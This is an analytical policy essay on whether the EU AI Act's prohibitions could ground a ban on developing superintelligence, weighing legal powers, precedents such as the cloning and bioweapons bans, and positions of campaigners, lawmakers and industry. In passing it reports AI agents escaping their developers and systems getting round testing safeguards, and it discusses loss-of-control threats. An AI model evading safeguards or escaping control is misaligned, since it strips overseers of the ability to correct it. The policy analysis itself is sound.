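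Campaigners have most reason to be dissatisfied with the timing of these powers and the burden of proof. The Act's chapter on models contains no approval procedure, so a provider can release a model while officials are still reviewing information about it. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) notes that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has urged companies to publish new models only after successful safety tests. The Act does not require them to wait for her consent. Unclear evidence about a model does not stop its release, whereas under the superintelligence statement it would keep the prohibition in force.

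The Commission does not need to prove harm to show a "serious and substantiated concern", and a model's behaviour in tests could be enough. An authority enforcing a ban would not have to show any danger, but it would have to prove that an unfinished system met the definition of superintelligence, which might well be harder.

A restriction is also easier to correct. If the Commission withdraws a model by mistake, it can allow the model back on the market once the provider has answered its concerns. That should make officials more willing to act on incomplete evidence, and courts more willing to let them. Nobody can reverse the release of a dangerous model in the same way, so easy correction is an argument for the existing powers only if the Commission uses them early.

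Whether the Commission uses its powers over general-purpose models to stop a superintelligence is a political choice. The Commission also promotes European industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. According to a New York Times report that Uuk summarises, the Commission's president and her colleagues had yet to decide whether to regulate AI more strictly, given the possible harmful economic and geopolitical consequences. Under a ban, legislators would already have made that choice. The Commission could still enforce the ban slowly, but it could not accept a set of commitments and allow a superintelligence to go ahead.

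Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, prefers the existing approach, with clearer rules and deterrent fines, to a ban on research. He told Soares that the AI Office can already obtain access to models, require mitigation and recall dangerous ones, but needs political backing, money and expertise to use these powers immediately. His argument is persuasive for models that companies sell in Europe, because the Office can take them off the market and cut off that revenue, but less persuasive for a system that its developer keeps in a laboratory abroad.

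### Changing the threshold without a new law

The Commission can amend the thresholds in Article 51 and add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, a power it does not have over Article 5. If better algorithms made 10^25 operations a poor guide to capability, it could lower the threshold. It could also add an indicator for a precursor capability, such as carrying out AI research without human direction.

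This flexibility would help with the erosion of compute limits, but a new threshold changes only which models fall into the class, not the duties that apply to them. The Commission could not use a delegated act to create a tier in which development is illegal. It could also raise the threshold so that the duties apply to fewer models, which is a risk for anyone relying on this part of the Act as a substitute for a ban.

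### Whether the Act is strong enough

The Commission says it needs no new powers. In September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slower pace, a spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties, including those on loss of control, apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Virkkunen likewise told an interviewer that the Act "covers the whole life cycle" of these models, The News International reported. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) summarises the official position as a duty to manage risks or face massive fines or even bans.

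The Act's text supports the claim about loss of control, since Recital 110 mentions unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves or train other models. Article 55 also supports the claim about the life cycle, because its reference to development would make little sense if the duties began only on release.

Other provisions suggest the opposite. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market, and Article 2 covers only providers that place a model on the market. The simplest way to reconcile these provisions is to read the Act as requiring a company that sells a model to have also managed the risks of developing it. The Commission's reading therefore works reasonably well for a model that a company plans to release, but it is much harder to apply to one that the company never intends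 to release, unless internal use counts as placing on the market.

Lawyers have not agreed on this. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that using these powers on unreleased models raises difficult questions of interpretation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape their testing environment. The threatened "bans" would be removals from the EU market under Article 93, which would not stop anyone from developing a model.

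In February 2026, months before the Commission could use its new powers, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, said the Act was not designed for the race to superintelligence. He also called it an important piece of legislation, according to PauseAI. Recital 110 shows that legislators did consider loss of control. But the Act mentions neither superintelligence nor human extinction, and Fournes is right that it was not designed for the race.

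Each duty in Article 55 applies to one provider and one model at a time. None limits how fast the most advanced models improve. Those models define the systemic-risk class, so the class extends to more capable models as they improve. A signatory that judged its own risks unacceptable would have to stop while competitors that used other criteria or sold outside the EU carried on. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has said she will bring the leading laboratories together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. The Act gives the Commission no power to set a common pace, so she has to rely on their agreement.

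## Arguments for and against treating the list as a precedent

Campaigners for a superintelligence ban could cite Article 5 as proof that the EU already bans some AI practices. Earlier laws do not bind a legislature the way earlier judgments can bind a court, so "precedent" here means an argument that legislators should be consistent.

### The argument from consistency

The argument has three steps:

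1. The EU forbids some AI outright. An employer cannot defend emotion recognition by showing that it raised productivity.
2. The list is open to new dangers. Legislators extended it in 2026, and the sexual deepfake ban takes account of what a system is able to do.
3. Superintelligence could do far more damage than anything on the list, so it deserves a ban at least as much.

The first two steps are true, and they rebut the claim that outright bans on AI are foreign to EU law. But the conclusion depends mostly on the third step, which nothing in Article 5 supports. Someone who thinks superintelligence is distant or controllable can accept all ten prohibitions and still oppose a ban on developing it.

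One limit of the list as a precedent is that a superintelligence ban could be the first entry to deprive society of large benefits. Legislators did weigh benefits when they wrote the list, which is why police may use live face recognition to look for an abducted child, but they gave up little by banning practices such as social scoring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects advanced AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and has an interest in that forecast, and less capable systems might achieve much of it, but the benefits lost to a ban could still be large.

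Campaigners do not seem to think the list already contains the kind of rule they want. Risto Uuk, who leads the Future of Life Institute's European policy work, said in September 2026 that Brussels was still missing "clear red lines", according to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum uses the same phrase for the prohibitions in Article 5.

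### Wrongs to identifiable people

One argument against treating the list as a precedent is that a company that breaks an existing prohibition has usually wronged identifiable people, such as an employee whose emotions it read or a woman shown in a fake photograph. A developer that trains a superintelligence and keeps it under control has wronged nobody in that sense. On this view, Article 5 is a list of abuses, and a dangerous research project does not belong on it.

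Supporters of a ban can reply that the law often forbids people from putting others at risk. Drunk driving is illegal even if the driver gets home without hitting anyone, because other road users never agreed to the danger. If superintelligence might kill everyone, its developer likewise exposes everyone to a danger they never agreed to.

This reply counters the principle, but it doesn't settle how large the risk is. Accident statistics show what alcohol does to drivers, whereas the danger from superintelligence is a forecast. The main disagreement is about whether careful developers could make superintelligence safe. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, the group that drafted the UK bill, sees no technical solution that would keep humanity in control of much smarter AI. He argues that engineers grow AI systems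 from data instead of writing them line by line, and do not know how the results work inside. Amodei, by contrast, thinks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small.

On Amodei's view, superintelligence resembles aviation, a dangerous activity that people can make safe, and the usual response to such an activity is to license it. Miotti's view is that no acceptable version exists. That would make superintelligence more like social scoring, which the EU forbids however carefully an authority carries it out.

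### Useful research

A capability-based ban would stop a developer from building a system even if it meant to use the system only to design medicines.

Miotti's definition limits how much useful research a ban would block, because it covers only AI that is vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security institutions. Very little medical research needs such AI, and a system that only predicts protein shapes would not qualify. But an authority cannot easily apply this definition to an unfinished system, so drafters add precursors or compute limits, which cover much more useful work. So far nobody has found wording that does a good job of both keeping the ban narrow and making it enforceable early.

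Another difficulty is that safety researchers need capable models to study. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, whereas he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". This is an argument against stopping too early, but it gives little support to opponents of a ban today, since a ban on the next level of capability would leave researchers with the current models and more time to study them.

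### Developers outside Europe

When Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for slower development, sceptics pointed out that most of the leading developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). The Act has little power over a company that trains a model in California and keeps it there. Mindplex's opinion piece *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* goes further, predicting that "if ASI [artificial superintelligence] is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it". It recommends building a benevolent superintelligence to police the others, but this assumes that someone knows how to make one benevolent.

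The prediction also assumes that outlaws could get the hardware. Miotti points out that one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and that one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines required to make them. An EU country therefore has some influence over developers that the AI Act cannot reach. But the Netherlands would use that influence through export controls, which do not depend on Article 5. Data centres for training the largest models use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images, but Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

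A European ban might help diplomatically. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would be led by the United States and China, and the EU could press both countries more credibly if it had accepted the same restriction. The effect would probably be modest, because other governments might not be impressed if Europe gave up something it was not planning to do. Von der Leyen told the European Parliament in September that Europe does not need to develop the frontier technology to profit from it.

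### Legal certainty

Companies need to know what the law forbids, especially when a mistake can cost 7% of turnover. Each new entry brings terms that courts have not yet interpreted, and a list that grows every year makes long-term investment riskier. Finland raised a similar concern in 2026 about adding prohibitions to a bill meant to simplify the rules. Courts also require the law to define offences clearly. They infer this from Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects people from punishment for acts that were not offences when they committed them. Heavy administrative fines can count as punishment for this purpose.

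The number of entries matters less than their wording. Before the sexual deepfake ban, the provider of a "nudification" app had to guess whether the ban on manipulation applied to it. Now it knows that its product is illegal, so a longer list has made the law clearer. An entry on systems that outperform humans at "nearly all cognitive tasks" would make the law less clear, because nobody could be sure whether a model met that description.

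However, only a few companies can afford to train such models. An authority could tell each of them in advance whether a planned project was legal, which would be impractical for the thousands of firms that use emotion recognition or image generators. A licensing procedure would therefore answer much of this objection, though it would add bureaucracy.

### The ban on reproductive cloning

Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a closer precedent for a ban on developing superintelligence than anything in the AI Act. In medicine and biology, it requires respect for "the prohibition of the reproductive cloning of human beings". The Charter does not define the term, but a 1998 protocol of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, does. The protocol prohibits any intervention "seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being", living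 or dead. It defines "genetically identical" as having the same set of nuclear genes.

The Charter has no police force or fines of its own. It binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law, so it mainly limits what they may fund, permit or require. The EU's research programme, for instance, may not pay for reproductive cloning. The protocol binds only the countries that have ratified it, and several EU members, including Germany, have not. Criminal penalties come from national law. The maximum prison sentence for trying to bring a cloned child into the world is thirty years in France and five in Germany.

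Four features of this ban help the campaigners:

- It forbids a line of development, whoever pursues it and for whatever reason.
- An attempt is enough, so prosecutors need not wait for a birth.
- Governments acted before anyone was known to have cloned a human being. The protocol came less than a year after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep.
- The surrounding science stayed legal in many countries. The Charter's official explanations note that it neither authorises nor prohibits other forms of cloning.

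The third feature matters most, because the Commission excluded hypothetical harm from its evidence in the first yearly review. Governments did have some evidence about human cloning in 1998. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, which suggested that early attempts to clone humans would involve many failures. The AI agents that escaped their developers in 2026 provide similar evidence about superintelligence, drawn from weaker systems.

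The comparison with human cloning is weakest on definition. A genetic test can establish whether a child is a clone, and a doctor who implants a cloned embryo knows what he is trying to do, but a developer may build superintelligence without intending to or noticing. There is also more money at stake in AI. Several of the world's richest companies are competing to build the most capable AI, while hardly anyone stood to make a fortune from cloned babies. Even on cloning, agreement was hard to reach. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty in 2001, but countries could not agree whether it should also cover cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the United Nations settled for a non-binding declaration.

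### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. More than 180 countries have joined. Unlike the AI Act, the convention covers armies, and it has no exemption for national security because its members promise "never in any circumstances" to do what it forbids. Each member must also prohibit the same activities on its own territory.

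The Biological Weapons Convention defines the material it forbids by purpose. It covers germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore keep a small amount of anthrax to develop a vaccine, but not to make weapons. The wording still applies after fifty years of advances in biotechnology because it does not list specific germs.

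The list would be a poor model for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company building a superintelligence to cure cancer would have a strong peaceful justification, but campaigners for a ban would still want to stop the project, because they think the system's purpose would make no difference once it escaped control.

The main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention is enforcement. It has no inspectors, and negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which advocates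 an international halt, cites nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as "some precedent" for verification. The nuclear and chemical treaties are fair examples because they provide for inspections, but the biological one is better evidence of what happens without them.

A superintelligence ban might be easier to check for now than the ban on biological weapons, because a small laboratory can grow dangerous germs, while training a frontier model takes a huge data centre and thousands of specialised chips. But the temptation to cheat would probably be greater. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969 after concluding that it did not need them, and no major power has reached that conclusion about advanced AI.

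### Who wants a ban

People who support a ban and people who support slower development may agree about the next step but want different outcomes. A slowdown lets companies keep building more capable AI, perhaps including superintelligence, while taking more time to make it safe, whereas a ban prohibits anyone from building superintelligence, at least until some condition is met.

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Miotti proposed a worldwide ban on AI systems that exceed a limit on computing power. He now defines the forbidden systems by what they could do, and wants countries to prohibit superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and intelligence sharing to deter others. His *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

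His 2026 treaty essay uses nuclear arms control as its model, not the AI Act. He observes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and he believes that even one superintelligence could be fatal, so the comparison is less encouraging than it sounds.

On 11 September 2026, more than 70 members of both houses of the British Parliament wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, asking him to support Alex Sobel's bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They included 15 former ministers and came from several parties, from Labour's John McDonnell to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Miotti counts more than 150 concerned lawmakers in Britain and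 Canada, but he describes them as wanting binding limits "up to a ban", so some may prefer less than a ban.

The Future of Life Institute also wants a ban, but it supports smaller steps too. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Mark Brakel, the institute's policy director, joins the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, in urging countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. Brakel also wants investment in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China.

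### Who wants limits without a ban

The call for global "red lines" launched at the United Nations in September 2025 does not amount to support for a superintelligence ban. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed it, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. As Armangau reports in *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*, the signatories mentioned loss of control among the dangers and cited the bans on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. The call does not commit them to particular red lines, and those it suggests, such as forbidding AI to launch nuclear weapons, carry out mass surveillance or impersonate humans, restrict how AI is used, much as Article 5 does. One signatory, Brando Benifei, is the MEP who prefers enforcing the existing rules to a ban on research.

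National leaders have been similarly cautious. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they cite AI systems that got round testing safeguards but also praise AI's potential to improve lives and advance science.

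In her September speech, von der Leyen said that the heads of the most advanced companies thought it was time to slow down on self-improving models, and added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." In the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), she formally commits only to discussing with the companies how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts" to pace development, so she supports a slowdown that the companies themselves would organise. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained to Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale".

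In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice. They would let low-risk applications advance faster but require stronger testing and human oversight for highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse ones. In their summary, they recommend learning from near misses but do not recommend a ban.

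Members of the European Parliament debated global AI governance on 22 October and disagreed about methods. Soares reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, proposed a "strategic AI restraint treaty" with binding rules for the United States and China. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and compulsory tests before a system reaches the market. The Green MEP Alexandra Geese objected to letting the companies set the rules and, referring to Amodei's essay, said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post". None of the speakers Soares quotes asked for a ban on superintelligence.

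In its resolution of 12 November, the Parliament took nuclear non-proliferation as its model. The model is ambiguous because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the others promised not to acquire any. An equivalent for AI might limit the number of developers without forbidding the technology. According to The Brussels Times, MEPs also proposed new Charter rights concerning people's likeness and the transparency of algorithms. They could have proposed a new prohibition alongside the Charter's existing one on cloning, but the newspaper reports no such proposal.

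### Amodei's preference for pacing

Amodei is the best-known advocate of slowing down without stopping. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing and for giving the government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then reaching agreements on pace, first among companies in democratic countries and then, as far as possible, worldwide. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

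His November essay calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The first reason is a good argument against a ban that bound only democracies, but a weaker one against a verified agreement that included China.

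He is close to the campaigners on one point. His proposed legislation includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which Brakel wants companies to limit now and which the British and American bills treat as a precursor to superintelligence. Legislators could therefore restrict automated AI research with support from both sides, though the two sides would later disagree about whether and when to lift the restriction.

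In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, should have much influence over the rules. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei suggested that everyone slow down. A leading company may lose less than its rivals from a common limit on the pace of development. This is a reason to let legislators and independent experts set the limit, but it does not show that slowing down is a bad idea.

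### Who puts competitiveness first

Some critics think Europe already regulates too much. In the October debate, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who helped negotiate the 2026 amendment, accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" for demanding more rules while European developers fell behind. She argued that Europe cannot shape the world's AI rules unless it also leads in building the technology. In the United States, officials and some technology executives warn that slowing down could give China an advantage.

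Kokalari has a point about influence, because a regulator with no advanced developers at home may also lack the expertise to judge what developers elsewhere tell it. But she was arguing against more regulation in general, and a narrow ban on superintelligence would cost most European companies less than the rules for high-risk AI do. A hospital supplier in Stockholm, for example, does not need superintelligence, but it would have reason to worry if legislators used a low compute limit or a broad list of precursors, since either could outlaw the general-purpose model inside its product.
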